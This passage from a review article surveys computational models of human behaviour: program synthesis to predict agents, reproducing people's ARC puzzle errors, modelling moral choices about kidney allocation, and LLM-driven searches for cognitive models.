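| Scripted agents | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
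| People acting out the scripts | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| LLM-controlled agents at home | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings. We can learn little from the AutoToM results about how inverse planning with a good LLM would compare with ROTE, because the LLMs tested had only 8 to 16 billion parameters. With two of them, AutoToM scored exactly zero in every setting, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to produce usable answers. Zhang and colleagues had run AutoToM on GPT-4o, a much more capable model. ROTE can evidently work with small LLMs, which would be useful in a robot.

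Jha and colleagues also report that ROTE predicts people as accurately as other people do. On the scripted agents, they found no significant difference between ROTE and human predictors (p = 0.31 for one step and 0.17 for several), but with so few predictors the test could have missed a moderate gap. Accuracy also varied by task. When the actors were people, ROTE was better at repetitive scripts, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L shape. Human predictors were much better when the actor was moving all the pink blocks to a corner, perhaps because they recognised a goal. But they were also much better at the clockwise patrol, which needs no goal, so the difference between scripts and goals cannot fully explain the results. Jha and colleagues suspect that a more capable LLM would narrow the gap.

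The experimenters asked the human actors to carry out the ten scripts, without showing them the code, so every run had a rule for ROTE to find. Success on this test is evidence that ROTE can partly recover a rule that someone is deliberately following, but not that people follow scripts when they cross a road or tidy a room, which is the assumption that motivated modelling them this way. Accuracy fell from 52% to 33% when people carried out the scripts instead of code, so even people who are trying to follow a rule seem to interpret it in their own way or depart from it. Recordings of people doing chores without instructions would be a better test. The household simulation doesn't provide these because LLMs control its agents.

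The programs can also describe behaviour poorly, which is a weakness in a method whose attraction is that people can read its models. In one example from Jha and colleagues, the LLM summarised a patrolling agent's behaviour as essentially random exploration. A sample program from the grid world picks a free neighbouring square at random, although the instructions required programs that always act the same way. Its prediction would change from one run to the next, so it would fail the first check that Kwon and colleagues apply to a candidate model.

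The main LLM predicted the human actors about equally well however strictly it had to follow the form of a finite state machine. Its accuracy was 30% with light guidance, 31% with moderate guidance and 30% with a strict format, differences smaller than the margin of error. In the simulated home, the strict format lowered accuracy from 54% to 44%. Jha and colleagues conclude that inverse planning may suit such tasks better, because the agents have goals and can't see the whole house. With a different LLM, however, the strict format scored higher than light guidance (51% against 44%, with wide margins of error), so the result may depend on the LLM.

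### Moving a script to a new environment

A script, like a reward function, can carry over to a new environment only if it refers to the right features of the old one. "Walk right for six squares, then turn" and "walk right until there is a wall, then turn" predict the same path in a room six squares wide. In a wider room, only the second still describes someone who follows the walls.

To test whether ROTE's programs transfer to a new environment, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one grid and had it predict the agent's next ten actions in a different grid. ROTE kept the same programs and weights. Its accuracy was lower than in the original grid but significantly higher than that of every other method. No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether a script inferred from a person's behaviour in one kitchen would work in another.

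ROTE also saves time on long forecasts. Its first prediction takes longer than asking an LLM directly, because it has to write and compare 30 programs. After that it only has to run them, while AutoToM and asking an LLM directly both need new LLM output for every step.

### Editing a correct program until it gives a wrong answer

LeGris and colleagues study answers that people have already given to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whereas ROTE predicts what someone will do next. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Researchers can learn little from a correct answer about how the person reached it, but wrong answers are more informative because many people often make the same mistake.

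Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS) starts from a program that solves a puzzle. An LLM sees this program, the puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and tries to change the program so that it gives that answer. The LLM makes 15 attempts, five each with a limit of two, four and eight changed lines. Software then deletes any lines that no longer affect the output, runs the program and keeps it only if the result matches the person's answer. A human expert wrote the correct programs for half of the puzzles, and an LLM wrote the rest. BCSS produces separate programs for each wrong answer, whereas other researchers' automated searches look for one model that fits many people.

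In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

LeGris and colleagues removed answers that were probably slips or failures to try, such as near-misses, blank grids and copies of a grid on the screen. This left 7,402 attempts by 1,387 people, with 6,261 different wrong answers. BCSS found at least one matching program for 49.1% of the attempts, and the closest matching program differed from the correct one by just under three lines on average.

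To test whether a computer could find these programs without an LLM, LeGris and colleagues tried every single-line rewrite of the human-written programs. This meant testing more than 16 million rewrites, which took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores. The search captured 25.8% of the attempts on those puzzles, compared with 52.5% for BCSS. Much of the LLM's advantage came from being allowed to change more lines, but an exhaustive search cannot go much further, because each puzzle has about 42,000 single-line rewrites and therefore hundreds of millions of pairs. With only 15 attempts per answer, BCSS also found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

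### Shorter rules that fit some of the evidence

The programs that reproduce people's errors are shorter than the correct ones. In an extreme case, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits its surroundings. Two common wrong answers match programs that always apply the same rotation or reflection, which makes fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary.

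BCSS would tend to find shorter programs whatever people did, because its edits never add lines and its clean-up deletes unused ones. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer as the target. On puzzles with human-written programs, this control shortened the programs by 5.2% on average, while the programs for people's errors were 19.1% shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is their estimate of how much people simplify. On the other half of the puzzles, the difference was 21.5 points.

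The control may not remove all of the bias. The original program already gives the correct answer, so the LLM can meet the control's target with changes that leave most of the program in use. The LLM has to change what the program does to get a wrong answer, and such a change is more likely to leave other lines with no effect. A stricter control would use wrong answers produced by rules of the same length as the correct rule.

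LeGris and colleagues also ran each program on the examples the person had seen. Among the captured attempts, 20.9% match programs that fit some of the examples but not all. These programs fit the first example or examples about twice as often as the last (36% against 16%). The two figures would be about equal if order made no difference. People may check their rule against the examples in order and stop early, or the puzzles' designers may tend to put simple examples first. Another 1.7% of the attempts match programs that fit every example but disagree with the official answer, so the people who made these attempts arguably made no mistake.

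The programs for the remaining 77% or so of captured attempts fit none of the examples. Anyone who had tested such a rule on a single example would have rejected it. Perhaps people often answered without checking, or had a better rule but applied it badly. Many of these programs may also not be the rules people used. LeGris and colleagues interpret their results as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough, but this best explains the one-fifth of attempts whose programs fit some of the examples.

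They also had an LLM sort the programs for the human-written half by type of error. The most common type, at 45.2%, is attribute misselection, where the program performs the right operation but bases it on the wrong property, such as by picking the rightmost shape instead of the odd one out. Another 11.9% of the programs leave out some steps, and 10.8% apply the wrong transformation to the right parts of the grid. The LLM couldn't classify 22.3%.

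### Human errors and machine errors

LeGris and colleagues ran the same analysis on wrong answers from two AI models that reason at length before answering. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, has a setting for how much it reasons. The table covers the 400 puzzles with human-written programs. Each row includes every puzzle on which that solver made errors, so the rows don't cover exactly the same puzzles. The last three columns cover only the captured errors.

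| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors captured | Extra shortening (points) | Fit some examples | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 14.7 | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 15.3 | 33% | 10% |
| People | 60% | 52% | 13.9 | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 21.1 | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 24.5 | 15% | 33% |

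When GPT-OSS-120B reasons less, its errors match shorter programs that fit fewer of the examples. This is better evidence for simplification than the human results alone, because all three settings were analysed with the same procedure, and any bias in it should affect them similarly. LeGris and colleagues suggest that limited resources lead both people and machines to simpler rules. For people this remains a guess, since nobody varied how hard the participants thought.

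In the table, BCSS's capture rate is highest for the least accurate solver, whose errors were also the hardest to classify. A high capture rate is therefore not a sign that the answers came from coherent rules. It would help to know how often BCSS can reproduce a wrong answer that came from no rule, such as a correct answer with its parts shuffled.

People and machines make the same broad types of error, but the details differ. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using only the operations that each program adds or removes. Given one error of each kind on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did hardly better than guessing when the machine was more accurate than people. Machines more often add arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often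 leave out a single drawing or colouring step.

People and machines also tend to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the machine configurations. A developer who used one of these models to simulate human raters might therefore get realistic kinds of mistakes, but on different questions from the ones people get wrong. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so there are few errors to compare.

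### Errors without a program, and errors with several

BCSS found no program for about half of the attempts. Some of these people may have had no consistent rule, and others may have used one that needs more edits than the method allows. Others may have made the rule more complicated than it was, for example by adding an exception that the examples didn't require. BCSS will often miss these people because its edits can't add lines. Simplifications are therefore overrepresented among the attempts for which it found a program, and the evidence for the main finding, that people simplify, applies only to those attempts.

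The captured answers have the opposite problem of matching too many programs, typically two and sometimes as many as twelve. Suppose the rule is to expand each isolated cell into a three-by-three square of a new colour, and someone leaves the centre cell in its old colour. One program produces this answer by applying the recolouring step to too few cells, only those around the centre. Another produces it by leaving out the step that fills in the middle of the square.

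To see how much this matters, LeGris and colleagues made 148 artificial errors whose programs they knew. Given those programs, the LLM assigned the intended type 85% of the time. When BCSS had to find the programs from the answers, the LLM assigned the intended type at best 76% of the time. BCSS found the original program in only about two thirds of cases, and when it found a different one, the LLM assigned the intended type 57% of the time. Most of the artificial errors needed only one changed line, whereas real ones need almost three on average, so the types are probably less reliable for real people.

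ROTE can narrow down its candidate programs because it has 20 steps of data, and each step can be evidence against a program. BCSS has only one finished grid for each answer. A second test grid would help if the researchers chose one for which the candidate programs give different outputs. Asking people to think aloud would help too, and LeGris and colleagues suggest recording response times and eye movements.

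Without such data, a researcher could choose the shortest program, or the one an LLM is most likely to write, as ROTE's prior does, but there is some evidence that people don't build their programs this way. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to construct a series of patterns from simple shapes. Participants could save any intermediate pattern and reuse it later. In one version of the task, each group of four patterns shared a hidden part that was worth saving only for use in later patterns. What people chose to save reflected this structure. An algorithm that saved whatever would most have shortened the earlier solutions did not reproduce those choices, and neither did an LLM writing its own programs.

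## Rules people use in moral decisions

Researchers can compare a person's rule for a visual puzzle with the correct one, but there is no official solution for deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. An AI system that advises on such cases might use a fitted model of a person's judgement instead of asking them each time. The model then has to predict the person's answers, and it also matters whether it bases them on the same reasons the person would.

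### One person at a time

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Some counted past drinking against a patient because drinking might harm the new kidney, others because the patient was partly to blame for the illness. Both groups would pass over a patient who still drinks heavily, but they would disagree about one who permanently quit ten years ago. A model that simply subtracts points for past drinking could predict both groups' choices well until it was tested on a patient who had quit long ago.

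Pooling people's answers creates a different problem. Some interviewees gave priority to patients with dependents because more people would benefit, while others thought this unfair to people without children. A model fitted to everybody might give dependents half the weight that the first group wanted, a policy nobody in either group holds. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Cousins and colleagues point out that there are no correct answers to test a model against, so the person has to be able to read the model and judge whether it decides properly.

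### Weights and the Bradley–Terry rule

The standard method shows people many pairs of patients and asks which patient should get the kidney. It gives each patient a score:

score(patient) = sum over features of weight × value

The Bradley–Terry rule, the two-option form of the softmax rule, then turns the difference between two patients' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. There is no separate β, because multiplying every weight by the same number has the same effect as changing β. Researchers fit the weights by maximum likelihood.

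Suppose someone's weights are −0.05 for each year of age, 0.6 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year on the waiting list. Ann is 40, has no dependents and has waited three years. Ben is 55, has two dependents and has waited five years. Ann's age gives her an advantage of 0.75, but Ben gains 1.2 from his dependents and 0.4 from his longer wait. Ben's score is 0.85 higher, so the model gives a probability of 0.70 that this person will choose him.

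*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) applies such weights to kidney exchanges, where patients with incompatible donors swap donors. People first said which attributes were acceptable grounds for priority (most ruled out race), then compared patients. The algorithm uses the resulting weights only to choose between sets of swaps that give the same number of transplants. Here the exact weights mattered little as long as they put the patients in the right order.

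### Thresholds and close calls

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise changed a feature before using it. Some, for example, cared only whether a patient had any dependents. Such an interviewee would choose a patient with one dependent who has waited two years over a patient with none who has waited five. If the first patient had two dependents and the second had one, the interviewee would choose the second, because both have dependents and the second has waited longer.

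No weighted sum can give both answers, because the differences are the same in each pair, one dependent against three years of waiting, and the model must therefore assign the same probability both times. Replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature solves the problem, provided the researcher knows that modelling this person requires it.

Other interviewees went through the features in order of importance. Researchers call such rules lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. A weighted sum can reproduce the strict version if each feature has only a few possible values. For example, if four features each run from 0 to 2 and have weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1, the most important feature that differs always determines the choice. A one-point difference in the top feature adds 27, while the other three together can contribute at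 most 26.

But people often ignore small differences. One interviewee looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". Apply the same kind of rule to age. If two patients are more than five years apart, choose the younger; otherwise choose the one with more dependents, and if they are equal on that too, the one who has waited longer. Now take three patients who have waited equally long:

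| Patient | Age | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 40 | 0 |
| Eli | 44 | 1 |
| Fay | 48 | 2 |

Eli takes priority over Dora, and Fay over Eli, because each pair is close in age and the number of dependents decides. Dora takes priority over Fay because she is eight years younger. A model that gives each patient a fixed score cannot reproduce this circle, however it calculates the scores, because Fay's score would have to be both higher and lower than Dora's. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people made circular choices of this kind.

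The interviewers described five ways of deciding, and many interviewees said the closest to their own was assigning weights to features and adding them up. They could say which features weighed more but could not give precise weights, and some confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues therefore trust the reasons people gave during the comparisons more than these summaries of how they decide. Each person made only three comparisons, though, so the interviews can't show how consistently anyone follows a rule.

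### A rule for each feature, then a sum

Cousins and colleagues start from five conditions, or axioms, that a person's choice probabilities might satisfy:

1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so P(A over B) = 1 − P(B over A).
2. P(A over C) is a continuous function of P(A over B) and P(B over C).
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival whom that patient would beat with exactly that probability.
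4. The effect of changing two features of a patient can be computed from the effects of changing each one alone.
5. The fourth condition holds except for certain context features, which may alter how the others count.

The fifth is a looser alternative to the fourth. They prove that anyone who satisfies the first four decides in two stages:

P(A over B) = σ(sum over features of h(A's value) − h(B's value))

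In the first stage, each feature has its own editing rule h, which turns the raw value into points. The rule can be a threshold, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature the person ignores. The second stage adds up the differences between the patients' points on each feature and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped function σ. If every h is a straight line and σ is the logistic curve used in the Bradley–Terry rule, the model is the ordinary weighted sum. If the fifth condition replaces the fourth, the editing rule for one feature can depend on the value of another, as it did for interviewees who thought dependents mattered only if they were young.

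The proof by Cousins and colleagues shows that their first three axioms together imply a single underlying score, although they call their axioms weaker than the classical ones and say that the second does not by itself assume such a score. With the logistic curve, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.7 each, A must beat C with probability 0.84. The model can therefore represent the interviewee who counts any number of dependents as one, but not the one who ignores small differences and ends up with circular preferences.

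To fit the model to one person, the method finds the points for each feature value that best predict that person's choices. The points can only rise or only fall as a feature increases, so a longer wait, for example, can't raise the points up to four years and then lower them. For the real participants, the method also tries each feature as the context and keeps the one that best predicts answers held back from the fit. A small penalty stops the editing rules from varying too much with the context.

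The data came from two studies by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Cousins and colleagues used 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second, with more than 300 answers each on average, and added five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews. They fitted every model to 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest:

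| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural-network score | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The two-stage model clearly beats the decision trees, but on real people it hardly differs from the weighted sum. It beat the weighted sum and the neural network on four of the five simulated people, whose rules the researchers wrote. The exception was a simulated person who counts how many features favour each patient. This rule can produce circular preferences. If A beats B on life gained and waiting time, B beats C on life gained and dependents, and C beats A on waiting time and dependents, the rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to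 A, each by two features to one. That may be why a model built on scores had no advantage there.

The case for using the model on real people therefore depends on whether its rules are right. In its rules for one participant, a first dependent counted far more than a second, and extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The weighted sum captured neither pattern but was almost as accurate (76% against 78%). Nobody asked this participant whether the description was right, and Cousins and colleagues say such tests with users are still needed.

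### The same question up to twenty times

Even a perfect account of someone's rule could not predict every answer, because people contradict themselves. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often this happens. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

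On easy comparisons, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. In the second study, where each question came up twice per session, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the three comparisons that divided participants. Two answers to the same question conflict more often than that, about 24% of the time for someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated question.

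Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs on average. The figure was 89% for a simulated person who applied a lexicographic rule without error, so small samples alone account for some of the disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, someone with fixed weights who chooses inconsistently in close cases would also score below 89%, and simulating such a person would have been a fairer test.

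A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with six repeated comparisons. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the comparison. Models fitted to two sessions disagreed slightly more when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of magnitude 0.12). Noise alone should not produce this trend, which suggests some real drift in addition to a lot of noise.

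Unstable people were also harder to predict. Models fitted to one person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training. A single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers did worse than the personal models for both stable and unstable people. This supports modelling people individually, but GPT-2 is old and small, so pooling may not be the only reason it did worse.

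### Noise, learning or no settled preference

If changed answers are noise, the weighted sum can already account for them. The person in the first example should choose Ben 70% of the time and Ann 30%, without changing their mind. The evidence fits this reading fairly well, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on one of the divisive comparisons people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. A designer who accepts this reading can keep one set of weights and collect more answers to average out the errors.

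Some changes look more like learning. One interviewee had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then started to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A model of this person should give later answers more weight, or let the weights change over time. The more stable participants in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, are harder to model. Their choices would look the same whether they had worked out what they cared about, which would make their last answers the best guide, or had become tired and taken shortcuts, which would make the first session better evidence.

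People may also have no settled preference. Six of the 20 interviewees were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted facts about the patients that they didn't have. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 comparisons, while another 62 could also ask for a coin flip. The second group asked for one 30% of the time. Comparing the two groups suggests that if these people had been forced to choose instead of asking for a flip, about 70% of their votes would have gone to the more popular patient, rather than the 50% expected if they had no preference. Many people who ask for a coin flip therefore seem to have a weak preference that they don't think should decide the matter.

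A model that covers this case needs a third output, "undecided", for patients whose scores are close. Treating either choice as equally good would not be enough because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, the patients care about the outcome even if the person choosing is indifferent. The system could refer such cases to a person or hold a lottery. Leaving close comparisons out of the training data would make the answers look more consistent, but it would also remove the most informative data about a person's weights.

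*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show why someone changed an answer, and recommends asking people for their reasons. A researcher could show participants two of their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. A participant who defends the later answer with a new consideration has probably learned something, but if they call it a slip, the researcher has grounds to discard it. The researcher would also need to test these explanations on new comparisons, because the interviewees' summaries only loosely matched how they had decided.

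## Automated search for models written as code

Cousins and colleagues chose the form of their two-stage model themselves and used a computer only to find each person's points. In an automated search, the computer finds the form too. A proposer, now usually an LLM, writes a candidate program. An optimiser fits the program's parameters to each person's choices, and a scoring function measures how well the fitted program predicts choices not used in the fitting. The best programs then go back to the proposer as examples to improve on, and the cycle repeats.

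### Equations built from a list of terms

Symbolic regression, which is older than LLMs, looks for a formula that fits the data instead of fitting the parameters of a formula somebody has already chosen. Sparse equation discovery is a version that starts from a list of candidate terms and drops as many as it can without losing much accuracy. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method, taken from physics and engineering, to study how people learn from reward.

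Their participants played inspectors in a phone factory. They saw 100 phones one at a time, learned whether each one worked, and after each phone stated the probability that the next would work. The true rate drifted as they went. The search received these estimates (Q), the outcomes (r, which is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one), the trial number, and a list of terms from which it could have built the ordinary learning rule, in which Q changes by α × (r − Q). With data from 455 people it chose this instead:

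change in Q = 0.11 × r − 0.24 × Q²

A second study with 177 people gave the same form, with 0.10 and 0.17 as the numbers. (The paper prints the left-hand side as the next Q, but its own analysis only works if the equation gives the change.)

A working phone always raises the estimate under the ordinary rule, but it can lower the estimate under this one. A person whose estimate is 0.8 lowers it by about 0.04 after a working phone, because 0.24 × 0.64 is more than 0.11. The estimate settles at about 0.68 if every phone works, about 0.61 if 80% work, and about 0.30 if 20% work, so people who learn this way underrate common successes and overrate rare ones.

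Participants with high estimates did lower them after phones that worked. Some of that drop may be due to carelessness, since a person who enters 0.95 by accident will probably enter a lower number next time, whatever they have learned. The new rule explained 20% of the variance in both studies, while the ordinary rule explained 14% in the first and 17% in the second.

LaFollette and colleagues then put the new rule into the models from nine published data sets, and it improved the BIC in eight. The original analysis of one of these, a two-step experiment, had found that people planned about equally at high and low stakes. With the new learning rule in the same model, they planned less when the stakes were high. The square is only approximate, since the exponent averaged about 1.5 when it could vary from person to person.

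The method can combine only measured quantities, and most experiments record choices without asking for estimates. It also can't find a term that the researchers left off the list. SPICE (Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations) partly addresses these limits by training neural networks to predict people's choices and then applying equation discovery. Jagadish and colleagues consider symbolic regression limited in what it can express, and LLM search much more general but biased by the LLM's training data.

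### Thirty programs from one prompt

GeCCo is about the simplest way to search for models with an LLM. The prompt describes the task, shows some participants' choices and gives a template function. From the second round on, it also includes the best program so far and a list of parameter names the LLM has already used, to discourage repeats. Rmus and colleagues tried GeCCo with three LLMs on four kinds of task.

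In the decision-making task, people chose between two options described by four yes-or-no features, each with a stated reliability. Psychologists have three standard rules for such choices. Tallying counts the favourable features, the weighted-additive rule weights them by reliability, and take-the-best uses only the most reliable feature on which the options differ. The winning program can imitate all three with a single parameter, a discount factor that controls how much the less reliable features count.

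In the learning task, people saw the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they didn't. The best published model had four learning rates and a term for repeating choices. The LLM's program dropped the repetition term, let the value of the unchosen option fade, and stored the outcomes people missed separately from those they received. Its average BIC was 78.0, compared with 85.2 for the published model. Fading also favours the last choice, so the program may just be describing the same habit of repeating choices in a different way.

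On two-step planning data from 16 people, the program scored 432.5 and the published mixture of habit and planning scored 437.4, where lower is better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The program learns at different speeds from likely and unlikely screens, and the researchers who collected the data had already tried a similar model. The fourth task combined learning with working memory. Rmus and colleagues report that the LLM's programs matched or beat the best published models on all four tasks. The feedback between rounds and the LLM's ability to reason contributed most to these results.

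### Evolving a population

An LLM that always sees the same best program tends to write small variations on it. FunSearch, developed for problems in mathematics, reduces this risk by evolving several separate populations of programs, called islands. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted it to model choices and called the result CogFunSearch. The LLM mutates programs by rewriting them, and programs that give the observed choices a higher likelihood survive. Using data from people, rats and fruit flies doing a classic reward-learning task, they report that the programs beat the best existing model for each species. The existing models were strong baselines because researchers had already put a great deal of work into modelling this task.

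A search that scores programs only on likelihood does not favour short ones. DataDIVER, the system in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, scores them on simplicity as well as fit. Its short programs also made new predictions about learning, and some of these held when checked against existing data.

Kwon and colleagues call their own evolutionary system DisCo. It has ten islands. Each prompt shows the LLM two good programs from one island and asks for four new ones, and from time to time the islands exchange their best programs. A run takes an hour or two on a single workstation. This is the best program from the runs on the two-step task that started with the mixture of habit and planning, rewritten in plainer words:

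```
for each trial:
    plan  = for each first choice, the sum over screens of
            P(screen | choice) * (best value on that screen)
    value = w * plan + (1 - w) * habit
    if the last trial brought no reward:
        value[last first choice] -= bias
    P(first choice)  = softmax(beta * value)
    P(second choice) = softmax(beta * values on the screen reached)

    option = the second choice on the screen reached
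    value of option     += alpha * (reward - value of option)
    habit[first choice] += alpha * (value of option - habit[first choice])
    multiply all stored values by (1 - decay)
```

The lines for "plan" and "value" and the two updates near the end come from the published mixture. The search added the "if" statement and the last line. Suppose β is 5, the bias is 0.1, and all values start at zero. A player picks left on the first trial and wins nothing. No stored value changes, so the published mixture gives left a probability of 0.5 on the next trial. The program subtracts the bias of 0.1 from left's score, which lowers that probability to 0.38. The "if" statement therefore models leaving a losing option as a reflex, separate from learning. The last line models forgetting. With a decay of 0.1, a value halves in about seven trials unless the player tries the option again.

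A comment in the original code describes the bias as a tendency to avoid options that have just failed, but its value can range from −1 to 1. A person with a negative value would be more likely to repeat a losing choice, so a reader needs each person's fitted value to know which tendency applies.

### Where the better scores come from

Kwon and colleagues started the search either from a published model or from a nearly empty program that ignores the history. The table gives the average BIC on new participants over five runs, with lower scores better:

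| Task | Published model | Search from the published model | Search from a nearly empty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Finding the best of three options | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

The gain on the two-step task is large, but the published model in this comparison is a simplified version of the original. It lacks the original's term for repeating choices and uses one learning rate for both stages. Some of what the search found may therefore compensate for these simplifications.

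Runs that began with habit alone also averaged 221, and their best program is the habit model plus forgetting, with three parameters and no planning. Forgetting can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement, and the score is no reason to prefer a program in which the player plans.

On the second task, the search did better starting from a nearly empty program than from the published model, which has separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. The best program from the nearly empty start is a plain learner with one rate, and dropping a parameter accounts for 3.8 of the 5.4 points between it and the published model. The best program from the other start also uses one rate but assumes that people forget the options they haven't chosen. It predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they will be to switch to it when it becomes the best. Checking this prediction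 would be a good test of the idea.

The memory result is the least informative. The published model has one parameter for how well a person tells old words from new and one for how readily they say yes. The winning model from the nearly empty start has two parameters with the same roles. Apart from limits on their parameters, both models can produce any pair of probabilities for old and new words, so the ten-point gain must come from those limits or from the optimiser rather than from a better idea about memory.

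### Programs that use the answer

DisCo's four validity checks screen out programs that give random output or that use later data or the choice they are meant to predict. In a program written by an LLM, such a leak can look like a psychological mechanism. For example, one program adds an "optimism bias" to the value of the option the person picked on the current trial, then predicts that pick.

To test how much the checks matter, Kwon and colleagues ran the search on the two-step task without them. Up to 18% of the programs it kept gave random output, and up to 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. One run reached a BIC of 36.8, which requires a program to give the actual choices a typical probability above 0.9. The best valid programs give them about 0.6. But runs that started from the mixture of habit and planning averaged a BIC of 224.5 without checks or pruning, about the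 same as the full system.

The pruning step identifies parameters that barely vary between people or that rise and fall together across people. The LLM then merges or removes them, and the shorter program is kept if its score is about as good. With the checks on, pruning made little difference to the scores (221 with it and 218 without it in the runs that started from habit). Pruning is meant to leave parameters that researchers can interpret, but its test is indirect. Two parameters may rise and fall together because the data can't separate them, or because people who learn fast also choose consistently. A recovery test would distinguish these cases.

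Kwon and colleagues also gave GeCCo the same LLM and the same budget of 200 programs per run. GeCCo lets the LLM write the likelihood calculation as well as the model, so a program can score well because its probabilities add up to more than one. On each task, only three of GeCCo's five runs ended with a valid program, compared with all five of DisCo's.

Which system predicts better depends on the scoring method. When the parameters are fitted to the first half of each person's trials and the predictions are scored on the second half, DisCo leads on all three tasks. GeCCo scores 838 on the memory task, far worse than the roughly 69 that coin tosses would score, because its programs adjust to each person's recent answers and fail when the pattern changes. When the same trials are used for both fitting and scoring, the two systems tie on planning and learning, and GeCCo wins on memory. DisCo's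 only advantage under both methods is that its programs are valid.

### Adding what people say while choosing

Several programs often fit a person's choices equally well. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested whether people's spoken thoughts would help narrow down the programs. They had 72 people talk through 19 choices between gambles and ran GeCCo separately for each person, once with only the choices and once with the transcripts as well. The transcripts went only into the prompt, so the programs had to predict the choices without them.

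With the transcripts, programs predicted ten held-out choices better on average (p = 0.001), and predictions improved for about 60% of participants. The best program also changed type for 69% of participants, most often from one that compares the two gambles' values directly to one that first works out a combined value for each gamble.

That 69% should be compared with how often the type changes between two runs on the same choices, both without transcripts. If it changes often there too, most of the change could be chance. The types also depend on the structure of the code. A program that subtracts one value from the other and a program that feeds both values to the softmax rule can make identical predictions, so some of these changes may reflect how the LLM wrote the formula rather than how the person chose. The better predictions are stronger evidence that the transcripts helped, but there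 were only ten choices per person, and the search also used them to pick the winning programs.

### Letting the system run the experiments

An automated search can also include collecting new data. In *AUTO-PSYCH* (2026), Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues built a system that writes models, designs an online experiment to distinguish between them, recruits and pays participants, and uses their answers to revise the models. Participants judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. Most people find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

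The system picks its questions by expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. If two models are equally likely, and one predicts that 90% of people will choose the first sequence while the other predicts 10%, a single answer gives 0.53 bits of information on average. If they predict 60% and 50%, it gives 0.007 bits.

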